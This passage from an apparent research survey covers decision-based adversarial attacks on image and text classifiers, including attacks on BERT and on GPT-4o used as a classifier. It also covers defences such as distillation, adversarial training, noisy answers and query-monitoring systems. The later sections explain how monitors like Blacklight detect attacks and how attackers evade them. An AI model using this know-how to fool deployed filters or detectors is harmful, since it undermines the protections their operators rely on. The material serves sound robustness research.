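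Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the search in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker tests angles of 45°, 67.5°, 78.75° and so on until one gives a point that is not adversarial. In the example, 45° gives (0.33, 2.33), which is adversarial, and 67.5° gives (−0.32, 1.24), which is not. A binary search between those angles then converges on 53.1°, which gives (0, 2). Starting from the same boundary point, HopSkipJumpAttack ended its iteration at a distance of 2.15.

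In two dimensions, a single plane covers the whole space. For the cat photograph, the estimated normal is so poor that the true normal lies almost entirely outside the plane. On a flat boundary, the semicircle search would shorten a perturbation of $10r$ to about $9.8r$, whereas HopSkipJumpAttack's first step would typically lengthen it to $11.7r$. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) also notes that the estimated normal differs greatly from the normal within the plane, because there are far fewer queries than dimensions, but it keeps CGBA's estimate because the method works in practice.

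SurFree also searches along semicircles, but it chooses its planes without estimating the normal. On a flat boundary, searching a random plane raises $c^2$ by $(1-c^2)/d$ on average, while a single query with a random tilt raises it by $0.405\,(1-c^2)/d$. Searching a random plane is therefore worthwhile only if it takes fewer than about 2.5 queries. CGBA avoids this limit because each search uses information from a whole batch of probes.

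In targeted attacks, the adversarial region may be narrow, so most of the semicircle can lie outside it. A variant called CGBA-H starts halfway between the current perturbation and the estimated normal, and halves the angle until it gets a yes. It then uses binary search to move straight towards the original input.

*GeoDA* (2020) relies more on the boundary being flat. It also estimates the normal from random probes, but the attacker can choose how much the probes vary in each direction, for example to favour low frequencies without excluding the rest. According to *CGBA*, *GeoDA* becomes less effective when the boundary is sufficiently curved.

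Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *TtBA*, form the new direction by mixing the current direction with the normal direction, using a weight $k$. A binary search finds the weight $k_\text{bridge}$ at which the boundary is as far away as in the current direction. Some weight between 0 and $k_\text{bridge}$ must then give a shorter perturbation, and they observed that two thirds of $k_\text{bridge}$ is close to the best choice.

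On a flat boundary, the best weight for a small tilt is half of $k_\text{bridge}$. The gain in alignment is proportional to $k\,(k_\text{bridge}-k)$, so a weight of two thirds of $k_\text{bridge}$ still gives 8/9 of the best possible gain. The preference for two thirds may reflect curved boundaries, or tilts too large for this approximation. TtBA also includes a way to detect and escape local minima.

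Khine and colleagues combine the semicircle search with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a shorter list of numbers and then reconstructs it. The attacker searches the compressed space and adds the resulting change in the reconstruction to the original photograph, which keeps the fine detail that ordinary reconstruction would blur. The attacker always measures this change from the same compressed original, so the reachable images are a shifted copy of the autoencoder's outputs. The search space therefore gains no dimensions, although Khine and colleagues say it can have up to twice as many as the compressed space.

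Like other subspaces, the learned space gives smaller perturbations early in an attack but can fall behind as the number of queries grows. In untargeted attacks on a vision transformer, its median L2 size was 8.9 after 1,000 queries, compared with 10.1 for CGBA, but 2.9 after 10,000 queries, compared with 1.4 for CGBA. In targeted attacks on the same network, which start much further from the original, the learned space still had the smaller median after 10,000 queries, at 5.6 compared with 8.3.

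### Keeping the edges of the target image

An attacker can also save queries by using the image that starts a targeted attack. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, assume a network recognises the bus mainly by its edges. Their attack, TEA, moves the smooth parts of the bus photograph towards the cat photograph and leaves the edges mostly unchanged.

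TEA first detects edges with a standard filter and blurs them into a mask $M$, with values near 1 at edges and near 0 elsewhere. Each proposal is then

$$x' = x + \alpha\,(x^\star - x)\,(1-M),$$

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel and $\alpha$ sets the step length. The attacker keeps the proposal if the network still answers "bus" and takes a longer step next time. At the first no, the attacker switches to small random patches, chosen where the two images differ most, and moves them towards the cat one at a time. After 25 failures in a row, CGBA-H takes over. Up to that point, TEA is a search that keeps improvements and learns no direction from failures.

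Swaminathan and Akgün tested TEA on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images and four networks. They report that it needed an average of 251 queries to reduce the distance by 60%, compared with 845 for AHA, the next fastest attack. AHA uses the average of earlier queries to steer its random samples.

Their table of distances suggests that this was a reduction *to* about 60% of the starting distance. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJumpAttack's median was still 92.8 after 100 queries, so the starting distance was probably at least that. A 60% reduction from 92.8 would leave a distance of about 37, but TEA's median was 53.0 after 300 queries and still 41.1 after 1,000. TEA has an advantage over AHA under either reading, but it was gone by 10,000 queries on ResNet-50, when AHA had reached 8.6 and TEA followed by CGBA-H had reached 8.8.

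### Learning the shape of the steps

An attacker who can't guess which directions are useful can try to learn them during the attack. CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy, does this by adjusting the distribution from which it draws candidates. If successful candidates tend to vary more along some directions than others, later candidates will too. The full method stores how every pair of coordinates varies together, which would take more than 22 billion numbers for the cat photograph, so attacks usually learn only one variance for each coordinate.

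In 2019, Dong and colleagues attacked face-recognition systems with a (1+1) evolution strategy that adapts its noise in this way.

In *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, Duwe, Münz and Hoos returned to the original CMA-ES with a larger population. Their attack, DACES, usually draws 23 candidates at a time. It ranks them by distance from the original input, with a large penalty for those known to have the wrong label. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards a weighted average of the best candidates and draws again.

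To save queries, DACES at first queries only one of its 23 candidates, the one closest to the original, since the others are probably adversarial if that one is. Once the closest candidate has failed, DACES queries about 30% of the candidates, and later all of them. This allows 80% more rounds for the same number of queries. DACES also starts at the original instead of at a distant adversarial image, and increases the noise until one candidate changes the decision.

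Duwe and colleagues ran each attack for 30,000 queries on 200 images per network. Their score is the perturbation size summed over the whole run, so lower is better. The table gives it in thousands.

| Attack | ImageNet ResNet-50 | ImageNet VGG-16 | ImageNet vision transformer | Average of seven ImageNet networks | Average of four CIFAR-100 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 108 | 90 | 214 | 146 | 41 |
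| HopSkipJumpAttack | 123 | 85 | 218 | 186 | 36 |
| CGBA-H | 378 | 79 | 103 | 304 | 32 |
| Dong and colleagues' attack | 214 | 161 | 380 | 255 | 91 |

DACES had the best average on ImageNet, although CGBA-H beat it on three of the seven networks. On CIFAR-100, DACES came third, despite the abstract's claim that it did best on average.

This is weak evidence that plain evolutionary search is still competitive. On ImageNet, DACES searched small patterns, such as 16 × 16 pixels, and enlarged them to full size, while HopSkipJumpAttack searched the full image. On CIFAR-100, where DACES didn't have this advantage, HopSkipJumpAttack beat it on the three convolutional networks, with scores between a quarter and a third as large. Dong and colleagues' simpler search also beat DACES there. DACES also had automatically tuned settings. A fairer test of the search method would run HopSkipJumpAttack in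 the same small subspace.

DACES seems to find perturbations that other attacks miss. When Duwe and colleagues took the best result for each ImageNet image from all the attacks, the average L2 size was 1.44, but it rose to 2.26 when they left out DACES. DACES is also fast, because a graphics processor can classify a whole population at once. An ImageNet run took 25 seconds on average, compared with 75 for CGBA-H.

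### Comparing attacks from 2018 to 2025

Papers can report contradictory results even when their set-ups look alike. For targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 after 10,000 queries, Khine and colleagues report a median L2 size of 18.2 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 50.9 for CGBA-H. Swaminathan and Akgün report 81.6 and 10.2, which reverses the order.

Poor runs of the older attacks are a likely cause. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's own medians for HopSkipJumpAttack were 38.8 after 5,000 queries and 11.0 after 20,000, which fit 18.2 much better than 81.6. In Swaminathan and Akgün's test on VGG-16, the attack apparently stalled, with its median staying at exactly 85.219 from 5,000 to 20,000 queries. Khine and colleagues' figure for CGBA-H also looks too high, since other researchers got far smaller perturbations from it on other ImageNet networks.

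Papers also differ in their starting images, in whether they report means or medians, and in image size. A 299 × 299 image has 1.8 times as many values as a 224 × 224 one, so a perturbation of the same L2 size means a smaller change per pixel.

A comparison within one paper avoids most of these problems. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* tests attacks from several generations on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. It includes the biased Boundary Attack but not the plain one. The table gives the mean L2 size after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and after 20,000 for targeted ones.

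| Attack | Extra help | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin transformer, untargeted | Swin transformer, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Boundary Attack (2018) | one substitute | 14.2 | 22.6 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| Dong and colleagues' attack (2019) | none | 10.8 | 15.6 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack (2019) | none | 11.7 | 19.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Sign-OPT (2019) | none | 8.8 | 16.3 | 9.9 | 20.0 |
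| GeoDA (2020) | none | 9.7 | not tested | 19.1 | not tested |
| QEBA (2020) | subspace | 3.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| SurFree (2020) | none | 13.8 | 23.2 | 13.1 | 18.7 |
| AHA (2021) | subspace | 8.5 | 8.1 | 17.0 | 13.7 |
| CGBA-H (2023) | subspace | 4.1 | 11.6 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| Prior-OPT (2025) | two substitutes | 3.1 | 18.0 | 4.9 | 18.3 |
| ARS-OPT (2025) | none | 9.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| ARS-OPT (2025) | subspace | 3.9 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

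Newer attacks are not always better. QEBA, which runs HopSkipJumpAttack in a subspace, beats the newer CGBA-H in all four columns and the full-space version of ARS-OPT in all but the last. The choice of subspace often matters more than several years of improvements to the search.

The biased Boundary Attack ranks better with few queries than with many. After 2,000 queries on Inception-v4, its untargeted perturbation was 28.4, much smaller than HopSkipJumpAttack's 44.5, but by 10,000 queries it had fallen behind. This fits Brunner and colleagues' remark that they tuned its steps for short runs.

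Substitute models add little when the attacker already searches a good subspace. In untargeted attacks, giving the subspace version of ARS-OPT two substitute models reduced the perturbation from 3.9 to 3.5 on Inception-v4 and from 4.0 to 3.9 on Swin. In targeted attacks, it made the perturbations 13% and 27% longer.

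## What slows the attacks: hardened models, noisy answers and query monitoring

A defence can slow a decision-based attack by moving the decision boundary away from the original input, by making the decisions unreliable, or by blocking the queries the attacker needs. Hiding the model's gradients doesn't slow the attack, because the attack uses only the model's decisions.

### Hidden gradients leave the attack intact

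Defensive distillation hides gradients by changing how a network turns its raw scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the raw score of label $i$, the probability of that label is

$$\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how evenly the probability spreads over the labels. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities at that temperature, and then runs the second network at $T = 1$. Its raw scores are now $T$ times too large for the temperature, so one label gets a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others get almost 0. Changing a pixel slightly then hardly affects the loss, and the gradient that FGSM follows practically vanishes.

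Brendel and colleagues write that distillation at first cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The rate returned to almost 100% once Carlini and Wagner computed gradients from the raw scores instead.

A decision-based attacker does not need gradients. Dividing every raw score by the same temperature does not change which score is highest, so the temperature has no effect on the labels or the decision boundary. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on standard and distilled networks, again measuring the median squared L2 size of the perturbation divided by the number of coordinates.

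| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.6e-3 | 5.6e-6 |
| Distilled | 4.2e-3 | 1.3e-5 |

FGSM failed on both distilled networks. The Boundary Attack's perturbations were 8% longer on the distilled MNIST network and 52% longer on the distilled CIFAR-10 network than on the undistilled versions. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes fairly similar, which understates the difference for CIFAR-10. But even there, the perturbation changes a typical pixel value by less than one unit on the 0 to 255 scale.

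HopSkipJumpAttack also succeeds against distillation. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested it on a distilled MNIST network, counting a success when the perturbation's L-infinity size was at most 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. On their undefended MNIST network, the median perturbation size after 1,000 queries was 0.235, so distillation seems to have made little difference.

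These results explain why researchers use decision-based attacks to check claims of robustness. When a gradient-based attack fails, the tester cannot tell whether the model is robust or its gradients are useless. If a decision-based attack then finds a small perturbation, the tester has an input that disproves the claim of robustness. If the decision-based attack also fails, that is much weaker evidence that the model is robust, because the attack may have missed a smaller perturbation.

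### Adversarial training moves the boundary

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it to label the resulting examples correctly. If this works, the distance $r$ from an input to its nearest adversarial example grows. On a flat boundary, doubling $r$ roughly quadruples the number of queries needed to reach a given perturbation size, as long as that size is still much larger than $r$. The attacker can't find an adversarial perturbation shorter than $r$ with any number of queries.

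Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested an adversarially trained MNIST network with the same limit of 0.3. HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, compared with 99% on the distilled network. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM), a white-box attack that repeats small FGSM steps, succeeded on 7.4%. HopSkipJumpAttack reduced the network's accuracy on the test images from about 98.4% to 87.58%.

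The white-box attack did slightly worse despite its full access, so it must have missed some adversarial inputs. The 11.0% is likewise only a lower limit on the share of vulnerable images. But Chen, Jordan and Wainwright note that the remaining accuracy is close to the accuracy after the best white-box attacks, so it is unlikely that many more small adversarial perturbations existed.

Adversarial training also slows recent attacks on photographs, though it stops fewer of them. In the tests described earlier, DPAttack succeeded within 1,000 queries about half as often on adversarially trained ImageNet networks as on an ordinary ResNet-50.

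### Wrong answers mislead a binary search

A defender can also make the model's answers partly random. Random answers especially harm a binary search, because one wrong answer makes the search discard the half of the line that contains the boundary and never return to it.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the attacker searches a line of length 5 for the boundary, which is 3.33 from the original. The first query, at 2.50, should get a no. If it wrongly gets a yes, the attacker searches only between 0 and 2.50, where every later answer is no, and ends at 2.50 with a point that is not adversarial. If the first answer is right but the second query, at 3.75, wrongly gets a no, the search ends at 3.75, which is farther from the original than necessary.

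If 5% of answers are wrong, 74% of HopSkipJumpAttack's 26-query searches on the cat photograph contain at least one error. An error late in a search shifts the result only slightly, but an error in the first answer can shift it by up to half the length of the line being searched.

Averaging over many probes tolerates errors much better. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the answers is flipped at random, the useful part of the average is multiplied by $1-2\epsilon$, so the attacker needs $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many probes for the same alignment. An error rate of 5% requires 23% more probes, and 10% requires 56% more. The increase becomes severe only when the answers are close to coin tosses. At an error rate of 45%, the attacker needs 100 times as many probes.

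Some randomised defences are noisy only near the boundary. A region-based classifier draws random points from a small cube around the input, labels each with an ordinary network and returns the most common label. Far from the boundary, nearly all the points get the same label, but close to it the most common label can change from one query to the next. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright found that this made HopSkipJumpAttack unstable. They fixed this by stopping each binary search once it had located the boundary to within 1% of the length of the line being searched. With 2,000 queries, the attack then succeeded on 82% of MNIST images at the L-infinity limit of 0.3. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a white-box attack designed for this type of defence.

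Errors that can occur anywhere are harder to handle. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced a fixed share of an MNIST network's answers with random wrong labels and attacked 500 images. They also tried sending every query three times and taking the majority answer. The table gives the median perturbation size as a multiple of HopSkipJumpAttack's result without errors.

| Attack | No errors | 5% errors | 10% errors |
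|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 1.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, three votes | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.75 | 26 | 26 |
| Boundary Attack, three votes | 0.80 | 26 | 26 |
| PopSkipJump | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The Boundary Attack probably fails so badly because it keeps every proposal that gets a yes. After one false yes, the attacker's current point may lie outside the adversarial region, where nearly every proposal gets a no. The attacker then shrinks the steps and makes little further progress. Majority voting reduces the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%, but that still leaves about 200 errors over some 27,500 decisions. Any search that builds on earlier answers will keep such errors unless it has some way to check them.

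### How PopSkipJump copes with noise

PopSkipJump is a version of HopSkipJumpAttack that measures the noise as it goes. It assumes that the probability of getting the original label rises smoothly along the line from the adversarial point to the original:

$$P(\text{original label}) = \epsilon + \frac{1-2\epsilon}{1+e^{-4s(x-z)}} .$$

Here $x$ is the position on the line, $z$ is the position of the boundary, $s$ is the steepness of the change and $\epsilon$ is the error rate that remains even far from the boundary. The attacker starts with many possible combinations of $z$, $s$ and $\epsilon$, and queries the position where the answer should reveal the most about them. Each answer changes how probable the combinations are, but never permanently rules out half the line. The search ends when another query on the line would save less than one query in the next step.

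That next step is the estimate of the boundary normal. To reach an expected alignment $C$, the attacker needs about

$$\frac{C^2}{1-C^2}\cdot\frac{d-1}{\alpha^2}$$

probes, where $\alpha$ measures how strongly the answers depend on which way a probe moves. The attacker calculates $\alpha$ from the estimated noise and sends enough probes to match the alignment that HopSkipJumpAttack would get from a reliable model.

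PopSkipJump also uses much longer probes than HopSkipJumpAttack, whose tiny default probes are a poor choice for a noisy model. Where the label probabilities change gradually, a very short probe barely alters them, so its answer is almost a coin toss. As long as the probes stay within this gradual zone, making them ten times as long cuts the number needed by a factor of about 100. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that HopSkipJumpAttack with repeated queries needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump, and that longer probes removed much of this difference.

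In the MNIST test, PopSkipJump needed a median of 14,270 queries when the answers had no errors and 17,931, or 26% more, when 10% of them were wrong. Stronger noise can raise the number to a million queries per image.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested defences that randomly switch off parts of the network, add noise to the input, or crop and resize it. In each case, PopSkipJump found perturbations about as small as HopSkipJumpAttack's on the same network without the defence. They conclude that such defences add almost no robustness. That is fair if robustness means the size of the perturbations, but they also say that noise can multiply the number of queries by orders of magnitude, which does protect a service that charges for queries or limits them.

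Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the distances at the point where the original label and a wrong label were equally likely, so an attacker who wants the wrong label nearly every time would need a larger perturbation.

### Watching for similar queries

All these attacks send many inputs that lie close together, so a service that records the queries it receives can look for such clusters.

All decision-based attacks need queries near the decision boundary, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright identify as a weakness. They suggest restricting such queries or having the model answer "unknown" when its confidence is low. The second defense would still leave a boundary to follow. An attacker who wants the label "bus" can treat "unknown" as another no and follow the edge of the smaller region where the model still answers "bus".

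*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design of a monitoring system. The service converts each query into a compact list of features and compares it with the lists stored from earlier queries. If the similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold, the service rejects the query or bans the account.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed an early query-monitoring system. A neural network, trained to give similar numbers to images that look alike to people, converts each image into 256 numbers. For every new query, the system finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is too small, the system raises an alarm, clears the account's record of queries and can close the account.

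Tests of the system on CIFAR-10 used targeted attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. The Boundary Attack always succeeded, but it needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms. NES, which estimates gradients from labels, used 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms.

Both figures work out to one alarm for every 51 queries. The system can't raise alarms any faster, because it needs 50 stored queries before it can check the next one. An attacker who loses an account at each alarm would need about 288 accounts to attack one image. The protection therefore depends on how many queries an attack needs. An attack that finished within 50 queries would never set off an alarm, and some recent attacks succeed on many images within that limit.

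Chen, Carlini and Wagner also estimated how much time and money attackers would need if they knew about the system and adapted to it. The most effective attack they found set off 97 alarms. If the service kept each query for 100 hours, and the attacker waited for the record to expire before every alarm, making one adversarial image would take more than a year. If the service instead kept the last 10,000 queries of each account, avoiding alarms would raise the attacker's bill from about \$20 to \$1,500 at Google's prices at the time.

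They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would cause a false alarm if someone submitted them all in random order. At that rate, a service with a million honest queries a day would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and the paper acknowledges that a lower rate may be necessary. Honest users may also send more repetitive images than a varied research dataset contains. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises systems that compare single queries because harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar.

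### Rejecting queries instead of closing accounts

Blacklight, the fingerprinting defence in the DPAttack test, is designed to catch attackers who can easily open new accounts. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compute a small set of hashes for each image, which are short codes that are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Each code covers a sample of the image, so two nearly identical images share most of their codes. If a new query shares enough codes with any earlier one, Blacklight treats it as part of an attack. The search time does not depend on the number of stored queries, so searching a large service's records is feasible.

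Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on datasets from MNIST to ImageNet. It detected most of the attacks after two to six queries, but needed just under 40 on average for the Boundary Attack. They attribute the delay to that attack starting from an image of the target class.

They also measured what share of an attack's queries each system catches. Blacklight caught more than 90% for every attack except the Boundary Attack. The system by Chen, Carlini and Wagner caught less than 2%, because it clears its record after every alarm and so can flag at most one query in 51.

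The difference matters if the service rejects suspicious queries but the attacker can continue from another account. A rejected query returns no label, so the attacker learns nothing about the boundary from it. Under these conditions, the attacks' success rate was 0% against Blacklight and 78% to 100% against the older system.

An attacker who uses fewer queries may still be detected. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated attackers who learned the exact gradient from each query, far more than a yes-or-no answer reveals. Blacklight still detected all the simulated attacks based on Carlini and Wagner's method and 81% of those based on projected gradient descent. Li, Shan and colleagues argue that false alarms are rare because harmless queries seldom resemble each other as closely as an attacker's do.

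*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that later attacks have greatly weakened detection based on query similarity, including Blacklight's. The paper therefore proposes that monitors also look for patterns over time in the model's answers.

### Attacks that need no monitored queries

Monitoring cannot detect an attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a substitute model and submits only the finished image. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore combined their monitoring system with a network trained on adversarial examples from several other models. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of one transfer attack from 59.1% to 16.4%, but the network's error rate on unaltered images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

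This training also slowed the Boundary Attack somewhat. The attack succeeded on 95% of images rather than 100%, and successful runs averaged 19,928 queries and 391 alarms.

An attacker who will accept any mistake on any image doesn't need an attack algorithm. Chen, Carlini and Wagner point out that their original classifier was right 92% of the time, so about 13 ordinary photographs should be enough to find an error. Independent sampling works well because errors are common when the attacker doesn't need to stay close to a particular image.

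### When a no costs more than a yes

In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that counting every query equally, as the discussion so far has done, is unrealistic for systems that filter out malware or harmful content. Such a system may slow down or suspend the sender's account after labelling a query as bad, but not after accepting one. The attacker starts with something the filter blocks and wants it to pass, so every "no" answer is a flagged query. Here, "flagged" means that the classifier itself labelled the query as bad, not that the query set off a similarity alarm.

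In the flat-boundary model, random tilts at the best step size get a no 73% of the time, while HopSkipJumpAttack's probes get one about half the time. For the same progress, random tilts need about 1.6 times as many queries as averaging, but about 2.3 times as many flagged queries. Learning from failures, as averaging does, is therefore more useful when the defender flags failed queries.

The ranking of search methods can reverse. Suppose an attacker is looking for the boundary among 1,000 evenly spaced positions on a line. A binary search takes about 10 queries, of which about five are flagged. Starting at the accepted end and moving one position at a time takes about 500 queries on average, but only the last one is flagged. The slower search is better for the attacker if one flagged query is worse than about 124 accepted ones.

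Debenedetti and colleagues found that existing decision-based attacks make many queries that get flagged, which probably makes them ineffective against systems that monitor for such queries. Their redesigned attacks reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some needed only moderately more queries in total, while others needed far more. They leave open how to design attacks that work well when flagged queries carry realistic penalties.

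*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts both the boundary search and the gradient estimation to minimise a weighted total of queries, for any relative weighting of flagged and unflagged ones. It reports lower weighted totals than attacks that minimise only the number of flagged queries. The best attack thus depends on how heavily flagged queries are penalised, which an attacker may not know in advance.

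## Commercial services, and inputs other than images

Brendel and colleagues also tried the Boundary Attack on two commercial image-recognition models from Clarifai. One recognised more than 500 brands, and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. The service returned names with confidence scores, but the attack used only the top name. Each photograph was a 100 × 100 pixel crop. An attack succeeded if the model returned a different name or none.

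For a few images, such as those showing the Shell and SAP brands, the perturbations were about as small as those for ImageNet networks. Most were far larger, with a mean squared change per pixel value of $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$, compared with about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ for VGG-19. On a scale of 0 to 255, that is a typical change of 8 to 26 units, compared with 0.14 for VGG-19. Brendel and colleagues describe the noise as slightly noticeable in some of the images, which seems to understate it at the upper end of that range.

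They give five examples for each model, chosen because the brand or face was clearly visible, but no success rate or query counts. The trial therefore shows that the attack can work on a commercial model, but not how often it succeeds. The larger perturbations could mean that Clarifai's models were more robust or that the runs were shorter.

### Recent trials on commercial services

*DP-TRAE* (2025) reports a trial on Baidu's object-recognition service with 50 images and a limited number of queries. An attack counted as successful if it misled the service's top three categories, which it did for 92% of the images. With only 50 images, the true rate could plausibly be between 81% and 97%. The attack started from perturbations computed with white-box access, presumably to a substitute model, and many images fooled the service before the queries ran out. The paper attributes this to the strength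 of the initial perturbations, so the result is better evidence about transfer between models than about searching with yes-or-no answers.

*GreedyPixel* (2025) reports tests on commercial vision services with at most 400 queries and 50 changed pixels per image. It measured success by the drop in the correct label's confidence score, which sometimes fell to zero. An attacker who sees only decisions could not observe that drop, and a lower score does not always change the decision.

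The DPAttack trial in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* is better evidence that an attack can work from decisions alone, but much of DPAttack's early success comes from well-chosen starting noise. None of these trials compares building on earlier progress with independent sampling on a commercial service.

### Speech: a distance without a continuous boundary

A sound recording is a list of numbers, so an attacker can measure how far an altered recording is from the original, just as with an image. The difficulty is that decision-based attacks rely on the model giving a prediction for every input, as *PhantomSound* (2023) points out. An image classifier always gives some label to a blend of a dog photograph and a cat photograph, but a speech recogniser may return nothing for a blend of two recordings.

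Conventional boundary searches failed on speech recognisers, and the paper concludes that the recognisers' decision boundary is non-contiguous. If the adversarial region is in separate pieces, a search can miss the closest one, as with the isolated "bus" pocket, and a small step from an adversarial input can land in a gap between pieces. The paper therefore uses a different boundary search, which injects split-second speech sounds.

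### What can stand in for distance

With text and computer files, an attacker lacks even the measure of distance that image attacks use to rank successes. A word cannot be changed by 1%, and the number of changed bytes in a file is a poor guide to what the file does. The attacker therefore needs another way to rank successes or failures.

| | Images | Text | Malicious PDF files |
|---|---|---|---|
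| Proposal | A small random change to the pixel values | A synonym in place of a word | A random change to part of the file |
| Yes-or-no answer | Has the label changed? | Has the label changed? | Does the detector accept the file? |
| Measure of progress | Distance from the original | Estimated similarity in meaning | How soon random changes satisfy the detector, compared with how soon they break the file |
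| Queries needed to measure progress | None | None | Several |

### Text: similarity in meaning

An earlier attack, described in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), chose the word replacements that most increased the classifier's confidence score for the target label. An attacker who sees only the classifier's decisions can't use these scores to measure progress.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, solved this in the same way as the Boundary Attack. They start with a text that already gets the wrong label and make it more like the original. They measure progress with a sentence encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers. Two texts count as more similar when their lists, treated as vectors, point in closer directions. They use the classifier's answer only to discard candidates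 that have gone back to the correct label.

The attack has three stages:

1. Replace words with random synonyms until the label changes, up to 30% of the words.
2. Restore original words one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong.
3. Improve the rest with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate texts, combines pairs of them and tries better synonyms. Texts more similar to the original are more likely to become parents.

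Maheshwary and colleagues measured what the second and third stages contribute by leaving them out. The table gives results against BERT, a widely used language network. IMDB consists of film reviews averaging 215 words. SNLI consists of pairs of short sentences, and the classifier decides whether the first implies the second.

| Stages used after the random start | IMDB, words changed | IMDB, similarity | SNLI, words changed | SNLI, similarity |
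|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.60 | 34.6% | 0.22 |
| Restoring words | 6.0% | 0.80 | 21.0% | 0.26 |
| Genetic algorithm | 4.2% | 0.81 | 18.0% | 0.37 |
| Both | 3.1% | 0.89 | 16.7% | 0.45 |

Keeping each improvement and building on it works well on long reviews. The full attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90.0% to 1.1% while changing about seven words per review. Restoring original words, much as Lowd and Meek did with spam in 2005, is enough to remove most of the unnecessary changes. On SNLI, where texts average eight words, the attack ends up changing little more than one word. That leaves hardly any room for gradual improvement, and similarity to the original text remains low.

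The encoder's rating is also only a proxy for meaning. When people labelled a sample of the altered texts, they gave 96% of the IMDB reviews and 92% of the SNLI pairs their original label. But one of the paper's examples replaces "ski" with "skating" in the second sentence of a pair about resorts. The first sentence mentions only ski resorts, so it no longer implies the second, and BERT was right to change its answer. Even a single synonym can change what a sentence claims, a problem that attacks on images can avoid by keeping the perturbation small enough.

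### Text attacks with few queries

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *LBA* that text attacks waste queries because they never reconsider a word once they have settled on its replacement. The best replacement for one word may depend on the others.

Their attack, also called LBA, can return to any of the words changed at the start. It scores each proposed text by multiplying two parts. The first estimates how likely the change is to produce a wrong label, based on how often changes at that position have done so before. The second combines similarity, the share of words changed, grammar and fluency. LBA usually moves to texts with higher scores but sometimes accepts a lower one, and it queries the classifier only about texts it has accepted. It therefore learns from past answers which words matter, whereas the similarity measure alone would treat words as equally useful if they altered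 the meaning by the same amount.

Guo and colleagues gave LBA and the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues the same random starts. With 400 queries per IMDB review, LBA changed 4.2% of the words and the older attack changed 22.9%. With 1,000 queries, the figures were 3.7% and 18.8%. On film reviews of about 20 words, LBA's lead was much smaller. With 150 queries, it changed 12.1% of the words and the best rival changed 14.4%, while the similarity was practically the same.

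These results favour LBA partly because Guo and colleagues judge the finished texts by the same four quantities that LBA uses in its score. Their ablation test removed parts of the score but did not stop LBA from accepting worse texts, so it does not show how much accepting them contributes.

Ten volunteers read texts made from 50 reviews in each collection. They gave LBA's altered long reviews their original label 90.6% of the time, but its altered short reviews only 70.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The language model GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the unaltered short reviews correctly and 66.2% of LBA's versions. The adversarial texts might have fooled GPT-4o too, but the volunteers' answers suggest that many of the attacks counted as successes on short reviews blurred or changed the meaning.

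LBA also attacked a version of GPT-4o used as a sentiment classifier. In a test on 500 short reviews, with 50 queries for each, it succeeded 71.7% of the time but changed a fifth of the words. That is four words in a 20-word review, so the successes probably include many reviews whose meaning also changed.

### Building a measure from many answers

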